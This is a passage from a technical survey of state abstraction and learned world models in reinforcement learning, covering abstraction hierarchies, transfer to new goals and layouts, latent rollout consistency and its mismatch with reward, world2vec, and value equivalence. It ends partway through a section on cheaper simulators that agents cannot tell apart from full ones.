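Some abstractions fail on a new task even when the reward condition holds, because they never satisfied the commuting condition. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest. Each kind allows every merger that the kinds above it allow. The last column gives the smallest number of groups for the original corridor, where both ends give a reward.

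| Abstraction | What merged states must have in common | Groups in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group, for every action | 5 |
| Q^π-irrelevance | Q-values of every action, under any policy that treats merged states alike | 5 |
| Q*-irrelevance | Optimal Q-values of every action | 5 |
| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | 5 |
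| π*-irrelevance | An optimal action | 2 |

Starre and colleagues note that model-irrelevance is another name for bisimulation. It is the only one of the five with a condition on transitions, and that condition carries over to any new task whose reward satisfies the reward condition. The other four depend on returns or optimal actions, which can change whenever the reward does.

For example, suppose that one hallway leads to room A and another to room B, and that both rooms give a reward of 1 at every step. The hallways have equal Q-values under every policy, so a Q^π-irrelevance abstraction may merge them and keep the rooms separate. If the task changes so that only room A gives a reward, the new reward depends only on the abstract state, since the rooms are still separate. But one hallway is now valuable and the other worthless, and the abstract model cannot represent the difference.

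The coarsest abstraction fails even sooner. In the original corridor, it can put cells −2, −1 and 0 in a "go left" group and cells 1 and 2 in a "go right" group. If a new task gives reward only in cell −1, the agent should go right from cell −2 and left from cell 0, but cells −2 and 0 are in the same group. Starting from cell −2, the best policy with one fixed action per group passes through cell −1 once and gets a return of 0.9, compared with the optimal 4.7.

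*Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) defines an abstraction without any reward, so that each task's reward can be added later and because matching the original reward would limit what the encoder can leave out. It requires the abstract state and the action to determine the probability of every real next state, which is stricter than determining the probability of each group. The corridor's lamp would have to stay in the abstract state, because whether it will be on depends on whether it is on now. A lamp that took a new random state at every step could be left out.

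### Planning for new goals

A goal is a simple kind of new reward. Van der Pol and colleagues encode a picture of the goal and give a reward of 1 in the resulting abstract state and 0 everywhere else. This reward depends only on the abstract state, so the plan can miss the real goal if the encoder dropped details that matter.

They tested new goals in the room with the key, in a version of that room with both a key and an envelope, and in the garment task. In the two-object room, the agents trained on fetching the key and then had to fetch either object. In the garment task, all the training goals were shifts to the left, and the new goals were shifts to the right. The recordings included pictures of right-shifted garments, but these were never used as goals in training. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal for the version of the method with one negative per record.

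| Task | Planning, training goals | Planning, new goals | Model-free, training goals | Model-free, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 8.6 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 67.3 |
| Key or envelope | 8.5 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 38.3 |
| Garments from training | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| Unseen garments | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The planning agent did about as well on new goals as on old ones in every task. The model-free agent handled unseen garments but not unseen goals. Its results on new garment goals varied a lot between training runs, so the difference there is less certain than in the rooms. For the rooms, the researchers discarded runs in which the model-free agent failed to learn its training goals, so the comparison favors the model-free agent more than it would if those runs were included.

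This result is probably due more to planning than to the particular training loss. In the key room, one of the autoencoder models did worse than the contrastive one, but it did no worse when the goal changed, needing 13 steps for the training goals and 10 for the new ones. In CartPole, the planning agent did well with only 100 recorded runs, but the goal stayed the same, so those results are evidence about data efficiency, not transfer.

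### New rewards in an Atari game

Liu and colleagues tested reusing a model in a much larger environment, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps and monsters, and rewards are rare. The researchers read the abstract state directly from the game's memory rather than learning an encoder. The state includes the room, the character's approximate position, the items it carries and the objects left in the room, but not the positions of the monsters.

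An abstract action is an instruction to go from one abstract state to a nearby one. A neural-network policy learns to carry out each instruction using the game's real controls, and the agent adds the action to its model only when this policy succeeds almost every time. The policy deals with monsters and moving obstacles, so the agent plans in a small, nearly deterministic model.

The abstract state also omits speed, which could break the Markov assumption. If the character walks off a cliff, it is briefly in the abstract state "above the hole", but it is already falling and can no longer reach the other side. The agent therefore counts a move as successful only if the character can remain in the new abstract state for several steps.

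The agent first trained for two billion frames on the game's normal reward. It then had one million frames to adapt to new rewards. In this time it revisited the transitions in its model, recorded what they now paid, and planned again. Each new task paid 1,000 points for one achievement:

- picking up a key six rooms from the start, with a penalty for taking other objects or opening other doors
- killing a spider five rooms away, which requires fetching a sword and saving it for the spider
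- entering a certain room six rooms away

The agent scored 717 out of 1,000 on average. A model-free agent with an exploration bonus scored 220 after training for a billion frames on the new rewards.

Liu and colleagues describe this as using a thousand times fewer frames, but that comparison excludes the two billion frames of earlier training. Including those, the model-based agent used about twice as many frames as the model-free one for a single new task. For all three tasks, it used just over two billion frames, compared with three billion for the model-free agent. The advantage grows with the number of tasks because the model can be reused.

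The experiment also avoided the difficulty of learning an encoder. The researchers tried a method that finds the character's position in the picture by predicting actions, but they judged it too unreliable to use with their agent because it was accurate in 64% to 81% of frames, depending on the game.

### Planning and model-free learning from the same recordings

In the comparisons so far, the two kinds of agent learned from different data. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained six methods on the same reward-free recordings and varied the quality of those recordings. They built 23 datasets in two simple navigation environments.

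Their planning method, PLDM, learns an encoder and a transition model together. It prevents collapse by spreading out the encodings and by predicting actions. To reach a goal, it searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the predicted abstract states as close as possible to the encoded goal, and it searches again as the agent moves. The other five methods learn policies:

- GCBC imitates the recorded actions, treating a state that the agent reached later as its goal.
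- GCIQL learns the values of states and actions for reaching given goals.
- HIQL adds a second policy that chooses intermediate goals.
- CRL learns which goals the agent is likely to reach from a given state.
- HILP learns an encoding in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction in this space.

In the first environment, the agent is a dot in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms with a door between them, and the goal is always in the other room. An attempt succeeds if the dot comes within 1.4 pixels of the goal in at most 200 steps. The standard dataset has three million steps, split into 91-step episodes in which the dot mostly keeps to one direction. In a second dataset of the same size, no episode passes through the door.

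| Method | Success with good data | Success without door crossings |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM (planning) | 80% | 34% |

Planning ranked last when the data were good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM learns only how the environment responds to actions, so it gains little from recordings in which the agent moves purposefully. Its measure of progress may also contribute, because two points on either side of the wall can be close together in the abstract space even though the route through the door is long. HILP trains its distances to reflect the number of steps between points, which may help explain its perfect score when trained on data without door crossings.

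The order changed as the data got worse:

- With only a few thousand recorded steps, planning did best and still succeeded almost half the time. HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods.
- With episodes of 16 steps, no recording showed a complete route between distant points, which can take around 90 steps. Planning and HILP could still combine what they had learned from different episodes, but the methods trained on pairs of states and goals failed.
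- With completely random movements, the dot stayed within about 10 pixels during an episode, compared with 28 in the standard data. Planning and HILP again held up much better than the rest.

Short and random recordings cause the same difficulty. A method that takes its training goals from the same episode trains only on nearby goals, so distant goals fall outside its training data. A transition model, however, only has to learn what happens over one or a few steps, and random movements provide plenty of examples.

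#### A new task

Sobal and colleagues then tested the agents on avoiding a pursuer rather than reaching a goal. Another dot chased the agent by the shortest path, and the agent had to avoid it for 100 steps. PLDM needed no retraining, because reversing the sign of its objective makes the planner maximise the distance from the pursuer. For HILP, the researchers reversed the direction in which the policy moves. They left out the other four methods because those can only approach a given state.

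Planning avoided the pursuer more often than HILP and kept farther away from it. Both methods had learned from the same good data, and HILP had been perfect at reaching goals with that data, so success on one family of tasks did not predict success on another. The reward condition holds in this task if the encoder preserves position, because the reward depends only on the two dots' positions.

#### New layouts

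Unlike a new reward, a new maze changes the transitions. Going right from the same position may lead to the next cell in one maze and into a wall in another. A model can transfer to new mazes only if its abstract state includes the layout, so that one transition function covers them all. The two-number representation that François-Lavet and colleagues learned for one maze would not transfer, since it contains only the agent's position in that maze.

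The second environment tested this with mazes on a four-by-four grid. The agent sees the maze from above and chooses its acceleration, so it also has to control its speed. The training data contained a million steps of random actions, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, and the test mazes were all new. PLDM was the only method that succeeded reliably, even after training on only five layouts. With five training layouts, the other methods got worse as the test mazes became less similar to the training ones. Every method succeeded at least 97% of the time when training and testing used the same single layout, so the mazes themselves were not too hard for the other methods.

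PLDM transfers well in this experiment even though its abstract state has 18 × 26 × 26 = 12,168 numbers, only slightly fewer than the 12,288 in the picture of the maze. Its transition model consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same local rule at every position. This plausibly helps with new layouts, because a rule for what happens next to a wall applies wherever the wall is. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of planning.

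#### The price of planning

Planning took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL, because the planner simulates many possible futures while a trained policy only computes its output. Sobal and colleagues conclude that planning was the only approach that remained competitive in every setting. They acknowledge that both environments are simple and that the results may not carry over to physical robots. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

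### Learning a policy on abstract states

An agent can avoid planning at every step by learning a policy that takes the abstract state as input. If the commuting and reward conditions both hold, the abstract states form an MDP, so standard methods such as Q-learning work. Otherwise, the agent receives the same input in situations that require different actions. Starre and colleagues warn that ignoring this can lead to policies far from optimal.

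Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris trained agents in this way after giving them a set of skills, such as moving a fixed distance north. Each skill runs for many steps, and the abstract model predicts only where it ends. The encoder learns to keep the information that helps predict a skill's result and whether the agent can start it.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Its state had 29 numbers, and it had eight skills for moving in the compass directions. The encoder kept the robot's position and body orientation but mostly left out its joint angles, which matter for every step but have little effect on where a completed skill takes the robot. The choice of skills therefore determined much of what the encoder could drop.

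The researchers trained the model in advance and then used it for nine goals. For each goal, a Q-learning agent practised inside the model and occasionally acted in the real maze. The real steps were used only to learn the new reward, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. This agent learned faster than two versions of Dreamer, a model-based method that kept improving its own model. In a second environment, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles and sees only pictures, it did about as well after practising in the model as after practising in the real environment.

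*Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (Asadi, Abel and Littman, 2020) builds the abstraction from solved tasks. An encoder assigns states to a few groups so that one policy per group reproduces the recorded behaviour as well as possible. With several training tasks, each group has a separate policy for each task, and two states share a group only if they require similar actions in every task. On a new task, the agent applies simple Q-learning to the groups.

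In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the agent must reach one corner of a square while avoiding puddles. The encoder learns from three randomly chosen problems, and the agent then uses it for a fourth. They report that simple Q-learning learned the new tasks efficiently, although the original states were continuous.

This is a form of π*-irrelevance, so it has the same weakness as the coarsest level. Asadi and colleagues cite a theorem by Li, Walsh and Littman that Q-learning on states grouped this way can settle on a suboptimal policy, but they did not see this happen in their experiments. Using several training tasks reduces the risk without removing it. In the corridor, suppose one training task gives reward only at the left end and another only at the right. The best policy is to go left everywhere in the first and right everywhere in the second, so the encoder may merge all the cells.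 An agent with this encoder could not learn a task that rewards reaching cell 0, because it could not tell when to turn round. The bound on lost value given by Asadi and colleagues compares the abstract policy with the demonstrated one, so it does not cover tasks unlike the training tasks.

Few studies have tested the simplest approach, which is to learn an encoder from random-policy data alone, freeze it, and train a standard agent on its output for new tasks. The grid experiment by Allen and colleagues comes close, but its grid had only 36 cells. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris supplied skills that already handled movement, and Asadi and colleagues supplied tasks that had already been solved. Sobal and colleagues used random data, but their agent planned instead of learning a policy on the abstract states. There is good evidence that models learned from random data can support planning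 in small environments, but much less evidence that their abstract states are a good input for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the dynamics when the pictures change

Sometimes an environment works as before but looks different, for example when a robot moves from a simulator to a real room. The old encoder no longer works, but the transition model, reward model and Q-network might still be correct if a new encoder produced the same abstract states.

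François-Lavet and colleagues tested transfer with CRAR, their agent that combines planning with a Q-network. They first trained it on random-policy data from many different mazes, then replaced every picture with its negative, swapping light and dark pixels. Using 100 negatives, 80 for training and 20 for validation, they trained the encoder to give each negative the same code its original had received. The agent then performed as before without relearning anything else. When they skipped this step, the agent had to retrain on the new pictures.

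This method's weakness is that it needs matched pairs of old and new pictures. These are easy to produce when the new picture is a negative of the old one, but to match a simulator with a real room, someone would have to put the robot in the same position in both.

Van Driessel and Francois-Lavet (2021), in *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations*, did not use the matched pairs. They froze every part of a trained CRAR agent except the encoder, then trained the encoder on negative pictures with the agent's usual losses. The idea is that the frozen transition model will predict correctly only if the encoder gives the negative pictures the same codes as the originals.

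In the corridor without the lamp, this would work in principle. Suppose the new encoder can use only the five old codes. Going right from cell 2 leaves the agent there, so the encoder must give the picture of cell 2 a code that the frozen model leaves unchanged under "right". Only the old code of cell 2 has this property. Going left from there then determines the other codes one by one. A ring of cells has no walls to fix the positions, so the encoder could shift every code by one place and still satisfy the frozen transition model perfectly. The mistake would then have to be detected from the rewards.

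Even when the correct encoder is the only perfect one, training may not find it. Van Driessel and Francois-Lavet used two trained agents as starting points in a small maze without rewards. Transfer failed 19 out of 22 times with the first agent and once out of 22 with the second. In most of the failures, the encoder had learned a flipped map, with pictures from the left and right halves of the maze swapped.

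They explain that the old encoder's first response to a negative picture can be roughly the negative of the original code, which flips the map. Most distances between neighbouring cells are still right in a flipped map, so the frozen transition model's errors are fairly small. To correct the map, training would have to move every code through the centre of the abstract space, where the codes would be crowded together and the loss that keeps them apart would be high. The transition model could adapt to the flipped map if it were not frozen.

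A larger experiment used random mazes with keys to collect. The researchers trained six agents and attempted six transfers from each. All the transfers from two agents succeeded, all those from another two failed, and the remaining results were mixed. Success depended much more on the starting agent than on the random seed used for the transfer.

They also compared other transfer procedures, using one agent whose transfers had usually succeeded and one whose transfers had failed. Retraining every part of the agent worked best. Learning from scratch came second and was more consistent than retraining only the encoder. Giving the encoder new random weights before the transfer made little difference overall. Training for the first 15 epochs without the losses that shape the abstract space let some transfers succeed, even from the agent whose transfers had failed before. These results support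 reusing the old dynamics as a starting point, but not freezing them.

The failed transfers were hard to detect from their training losses, which were only slightly higher than those of successful transfers. Yet some of the agents in failed transfers scored −5, the score for spending 50 steps in a maze without finding a key.

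## Testing whether a learned model follows the real dynamics

The training losses barely distinguished the failed transfers from the successful ones. A high reward for the agent is also weak evidence that its model satisfies the commuting condition. In the corridor, the averaged model that merged cells 0 and 1 predicted transitions wrongly and still led to optimal actions. Learned values can also make up for a bad model. An agent with the correct value of every cell only has to predict one step ahead to choose the best action, so its return would be the same even if the model's five-step predictions were wrong.

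### Strong agents with weak models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, evaluated agents' world models separately from the agents themselves. They trained five agents that alternate between collecting real experience, improving a world model and improving a policy inside that model. They then froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it using the agent's own learning procedure, and tested that policy in the real game. A game's score is the point difference when one side reaches 21, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

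| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. The researchers repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and the new policy scored lower in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent.

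The models made obvious errors when an independently trained player chose the actions. The ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight, and in one model the paddle did not respond to commands. The predicted images looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy produces, because new experience keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the model partway through training and let the policy continue to learn. Two agents got worse, a third was less affected, a fourth was unaffected, and the fifth showed no steady trend, so the explanation is at most partial.

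Another likely cause is that the ball covers very few pixels, so errors in drawing it add little to the training loss. Adding an extra loss on the ball's pixels raised the scores of policies trained in frozen models by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, but the best of them still averaged only −1.

### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's standard of a faithful model makes no reference to reward. A single picture usually does not show how fast things are moving, so their encoder takes all observations and actions up to the present. Let zₜ be its output at time t. The model is faithful if, from some fixed number of steps onwards, two conditions hold on every trajectory:

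- Dynamics equivariance: F(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.
- State sufficiency: if two encodings are equal, even from different trajectories and times, the real states are equal too.

The first is the commuting condition for an encoder with memory, and the second rules out merging states, although an MDP homomorphism allows it. The definition has no reward equation and doesn't need one, because if the encoding determines the state, any reward that depends on the state and action is also a function of the encoding and action. The definition assumes deterministic transitions, so it covers a lamp that alternates at every step but not one that switches at random.

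To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model starts from an encoded observation and predicts H steps ahead, using its own predictions as inputs and the actions that the agent really took. The prediction ẑ is then compared with z, the encoding of what actually happened:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²,

where the sums run over test episodes and z̄ is the average encoding after H steps. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon, and always predicting the average scores 0%.

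For example, suppose the corridor's cells lie one unit apart on a line, and a model is right everywhere except at the walls, where it predicts that the agent walks straight through. With a random agent, the squared error after one step averages 0.2 and the variance of the cell's position is 2, so LRC(1) is 90%. The errors accumulate, so LRC falls to 45% after three steps and below zero after five.

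An encoder can get a high LRC by keeping only what is easy to predict. If the lamp alternated at every step, an encoder that kept only the lamp would score 100% at every horizon, even though its encoding would contain nothing about the agent's cell. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore add a decoding test. They freeze the model and train a small network to recover each variable of the real state from the encoding. They report the network's error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers, so 100% means that the network does no better than the control. A low average error still does not prove that every pair of states has different encodings.

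They also checked that LRC reflects errors in the physical state and not just in each model's own coordinates. They decoded the predictions into physical states and scored those, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LRC.

### Three models in three simple environments

The study compares three models with different training signals:

- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, and trains a policy on predicted trajectories.
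- TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction. It plans three steps ahead and uses a learned value to estimate everything after that.
- LeWorldModel, the method of Maes and colleagues with the Gaussian target, uses neither rewards nor reconstruction.

The environments are Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, CartPole, where it swings a pole upright by moving a cart, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. This CartPole task is harder than the balancing task in earlier sections because the pole starts out hanging down. The state consists of three numbers in Pendulum, five in CartPole and six in Reacher. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained every model both on these numbers and on pictures, with four runs each, and tested them on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

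The following table shows the CartPole results. LRC is for ten steps, or 0.2 seconds.

| Model | LRC from raw states | LRC from pictures | Velocity error from raw states | Velocity error from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

From raw states, the models earned rewards of 871, 878 and 757, out of a maximum of about 1,000. From pictures, LeWorldModel's reward fell to 151, although its LRC was still 96.7%. The other two still solved the task, and the companion paper *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports rewards from pictures of 899 for DreamerV3 and 894 for TD-MPC2. So LeWorldModel had the best predictions but by far the lowest reward, while the model with the worst predictions earned about 900.

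LeWorldModel has no learned policy or value, so the researchers had to plan with its predictions alone, and swinging the pole up takes longer than the 0.2 seconds in the table. Its high LRC score may also hide a weakness, because LRC adds up squared errors over all coordinates and a variable that takes up little of the abstract space hardly affects the total. The decoding test shows that the encoding represents velocity much less accurately than the raw-state version does.

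To check whether the low scores came from testing the models in states that their own controllers rarely visit, the researchers repeated the test on trajectories that each model's own controller produced. LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher from pictures, where it collapsed within a few steps on random data but levelled off near 70% on the model's own trajectories.

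To see whether the mismatch extends beyond these environments, they also examined a published version of TD-MPC2 that had learned 30 simulated control tasks from raw states. Across the tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps had a rank correlation of −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. In most tasks with a two-legged walker, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero. LRC tended to be lower in tasks with more state variables.

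### What makes the predictions go wrong

If TD-MPC2's learned values and policy make up for bad predictions, removing them should reveal those errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze its transition model and planned with that alone. They decoded each predicted state and scored plans by how far the decoded states were from the goal. Without a learned value to estimate later rewards, the planner had to predict 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up the pole. At those horizons, models trained on raw states still reached a reward of about 900, while models trained on images reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds of model succeeded on Reacher, where planning one step ahead was enough to reach about 950.

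A model that takes images as input has to infer velocity from several frames. In the next test, the researchers retrained the CartPole models with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. The transition model still had to predict how these velocities change during a rollout.

| Model and pictures per input | LRC at ten steps | LRC with velocity added |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three pictures | 29.6% | 80.8% |
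| TD-MPC2, one picture | 27.7% | 79.5% |
| LeWorldModel, three pictures | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| LeWorldModel, one picture | 79.4% | 99.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% |

Missing velocity therefore explains much but not all of TD-MPC2's poor score, since the version trained on raw states reached 97.4%. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because its encoder receives the velocity but the part that predicts ahead does not. With three pictures instead of one, LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178. The one-picture version had an LRC of almost 80% even though its velocity error was 130%, worse than the control, so LRC has to be read alongside the decoding test.

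Pictures also present the state in an awkward form. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the pictures with CartPole's five state numbers, passed through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible scrambling function. Scrambling loses no information and does not change the real dynamics. In a finite environment such as the corridor, it would only rename the cells, and a transition table would work just as well. But LeWorldModel, which is a neural network, solved the task only with no scrambling or one layer, and failed with two or three. Its error in decoding positions was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, so a planner can fail even when the encoding looks nearly perfect.

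Low LRC does not always lead to poor control either. In a simulation without any learned model, the researchers planned with CartPole's true dynamics and added noise only to the encoder. LRC fell sharply because small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout, but the reward could stay high because the planner replans every few steps and doesn't depend on one long prediction.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as proof that all world models fail this way. They tested only three kinds of model, and their main environments are simple and deterministic. Stochastic, discrete or much larger environments could give different results.

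### Training on longer rollouts

World2vec is the same group's attempt to learn a faithful model from pictures without rewards. Most earlier methods train on one-step predictions. World2vec instead rolls the model out for K steps during training, usually 10 to 40, and penalises the error at each one:

(1/K) Σ ‖zⱼ − ẑⱼ‖² + λ · (penalty against collapse), with the sum over j = 1, …, K.

Small errors that grow during a rollout now count towards the loss. The transition model also predicts how fast the abstract state is changing,

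ẑⱼ₊₁ = ẑⱼ + Δt · f(ẑⱼ, aⱼ),

where Δt is the time between observations. This resembles the displacement that van der Pol and colleagues add to the current state, but the explicit time step makes it possible to run the model at another speed. In a demonstration on Reacher, a model trained at 10 steps per second earned 903 at that rate and 952 at 50 steps per second.

The penalty against collapse is either contrastive or the Gaussian one from LeWorldModel. Because collapse can inflate LRC, Schmidt and colleagues also measure equivariance accuracy, which is how often the prediction is closer to the encoding of the true future observation than to any of 512 other encodings. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

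All the models in the table learned from pictures. LRC and equivariance accuracy are measured one second ahead and averaged over the three environments. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Model | Parameters | LRC | Equivariance accuracy | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 53% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 12% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
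| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0% | 2% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| World2vec, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 96% | 68% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| World2vec, contrastive | 0.3 million | 98% | 71% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The contrastive version solved Pendulum and Reacher from 200,000 frames of random-policy data in each environment, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained for up to a million steps with rewards. The comparison somewhat favours world2vec, because the researchers report the best planner for each environment. LeWorldModel's zero is consistent with its 96.7% on CartPole, which came from a model with different training data, tested over a horizon five times shorter. The gap was much smaller in the goal-reaching test from LeWorldModel's own paper. For Reacher goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded 82% of the time and the contrastive world2vec 86%. For goals 200 steps away, the figures were 53% and 80%.

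Longer training rollouts made the largest difference. On CartPole, the Gaussian version's LRC rose from 0% with one-step training to 89% with 40 steps. But the share of the real state's variation that a decoder could recover stayed at about 38%. The model got much better at predicting its own encoding but didn't encode more of the state, which probably contributes to its failure at the task. The contrastive version also failed, even though it encoded about 80%.

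Both versions solved CartPole when the input was scrambled position and angle instead of pictures, with rewards falling from about 850 to 700 as the scrambling increased from one layer to five. The remaining difficulty in CartPole therefore comes from the pictures rather than the dynamics of the cart and pole.

Schmidt and colleagues also tried to recover the equations of motion. They replaced the neural transition model with a sum of polynomial terms and trained it on 71 chaotic systems without actions, again with scrambled states. For one system with especially good results, they converted the learned coefficients back to the original coordinates and could identify its equations from them. Recovery improved when the real dynamics contained more noise. In the median system, the share of the state's variation explained by a linear map from the encoding rose from about 70% without noise to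 97% with the most noise. This fits the identifiability theory, which requires the state to vary in every direction.

### When a model may leave things out

Requiring a model to follow the real dynamics is arguably too strict. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes judging a model by the calculations an agent makes with it. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the calculation is the Bellman update, which adds the expected reward for the next step to γ times the expected value of v after that step. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

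A model of the corridor in which the lamp never switches gives exactly the same updates as the real corridor if v depends only on the cell, so it is as good as the true model for any task that ignores the lamp. But if v is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, then starting with the lamp on, the expected value of v after one step is 0.9 in the real corridor and 1 in the model. As the test includes more policies and functions, fewer models match the real updates, until only the true model remains.

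This answers the demand for state sufficiency well, but it is a weaker defence of low LRC. An encoder that cleanly dropped irrelevant variables would keep only what the model can predict, so its LRC would be 100%. A low LRC can still be harmless if the encoding contains irrelevant variables that the model predicts badly. That probably doesn't fully explain TD-MPC2's low LRC, because its transition model could not support planning on CartPole without the learned values. The model was good enough for the task those values were trained on, but a new goal would need new values or better predictions.

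### Whether behavioural metrics filter out distractions

If a model may leave things out, one has to check that it leaves out the right ones. Researchers have often used approximate versions of the bisimulation metric for this purpose, training the encoder so that distances between encodings match differences in rewards and future behaviour. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with DeepMDP (the method of Gelada and colleagues) and SAC (a standard model-free method). The experiments covered 20 tasks with raw states and 14 with pictures, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. The distractions included extra random numbers in the state and photographs, videos or random noise behind a simulated robot.

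They measured filtering with a denoising factor,

(N − P) / (N + P),

where P is the average distance between the encodings of two observations that differ only in the distraction, and N is the average distance between the encodings of two randomly chosen observations. In the corridor, P compares observations from the same cell with independently chosen lamp states. An encoder that drops the lamp has P = 0 and a factor of 1. One that keeps only the lamp has P = N and a factor of 0. If the encoder places the cells one unit apart and gives the lamp its own coordinate with a gap of one unit, the factor is about 0.57.

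The metric method SimSR did best in most of the raw-state tasks, and another metric method, RAP, did best in most of the picture tasks. But SimSR's success owed more to two other features than to its metric. It trains the encoder and a transition model to predict the next abstract state, and it normalises its encodings to a fixed length. Removing the prediction loss made SimSR much worse. Adding a similar normalisation to DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, made DeepMDP about as good as SimSR. In a task where a four-legged robot had to run, for example, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 381 to 891, compared with 847 for SimSR.

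Luo and colleagues isolated the metric's contribution by training a separate encoder on data from a SAC agent, without letting the encoder influence the agent. Training with the metric losses alone filtered out some noise, but less than training with the prediction loss alone. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally gave no improvement. Most of the filtering therefore came from the prediction loss, which trains the model to satisfy the commuting condition.

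There are theoretical reasons why the metric losses might work less well than expected. Unlike the exact bisimulation metric, the practical versions depend on the agent's current policy, which may react to the distraction. They also estimate distances between states from data that earlier policies collected.

The study also weakens some earlier evidence for metric learning, much of which came from tasks with black-and-white videos in the background. These tasks turned out to be barely harder than those with a plain background, even for SAC.

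The isolated tests used six raw-state tasks with noise that changes completely at every step. Like the corridor's lamp, this is the easiest kind of noise to remove with a prediction loss, whereas keeping a distraction that never changes doesn't increase the loss. In the picture tasks, all the methods struggled with background photographs they had not seen in training.

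## Partially observed environments and simulators for testing AI agents

Most of the encoders so far received the full state, or images that showed nearly all of it, but many agents observe much less. Suppose the agent in the corridor can sense only whether it is in an end cell. Cells −1, 0 and 1 then look the same, and moving right from "middle" sometimes leads to "end" and sometimes doesn't. An encoder that uses one observation at a time cannot satisfy the commuting condition unless it ignores the sensor reading.

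Such an agent can only compare a model with the outcomes that follow its actions. The model therefore has to reproduce how sequences of actions lead to sequences of outcomes, and many hidden mechanisms do this equally well. For example, the ten-state and five-state corridors produce the same sensor readings, and adding a thousand lamps that the agent can't see wouldn't change those readings.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply this freedom to simulators in which developers test AI agents before deployment. An accurate simulator can need so much computation that it limits how much developers can test. Rosas and colleagues look for simulators that need less computation but that no agent could distinguish from the full one. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that it is connected to a computer because it receives the same signals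 it would from the world.

### Interfaces and transducers

An interface specifies the probability of every sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. An outcome is everything the agent receives in one step, including any reward. Outcomes up to a given step must not depend on actions the agent takes later.

Two simulators with the same interface are indistinguishable to any agent, however capable. To see why, let hₜ be the history of actions and outcomes before step t. The probability of a whole interaction is the product, over all steps, of

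π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(yₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

The first factor is the agent's policy, and the interface determines the second. If the interface is the same, so is the probability of everything the agent could experience. This assumes that the agent affects the world only through the listed actions and that the designer knows the real interface.

A transducer is a machine with memory that produces an interface. When it is in memory state s and receives action a, it emits outcome y and moves to memory state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). The probability of a sequence of outcomes is

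p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ) = Σ p(s₀) κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) … κ(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ),

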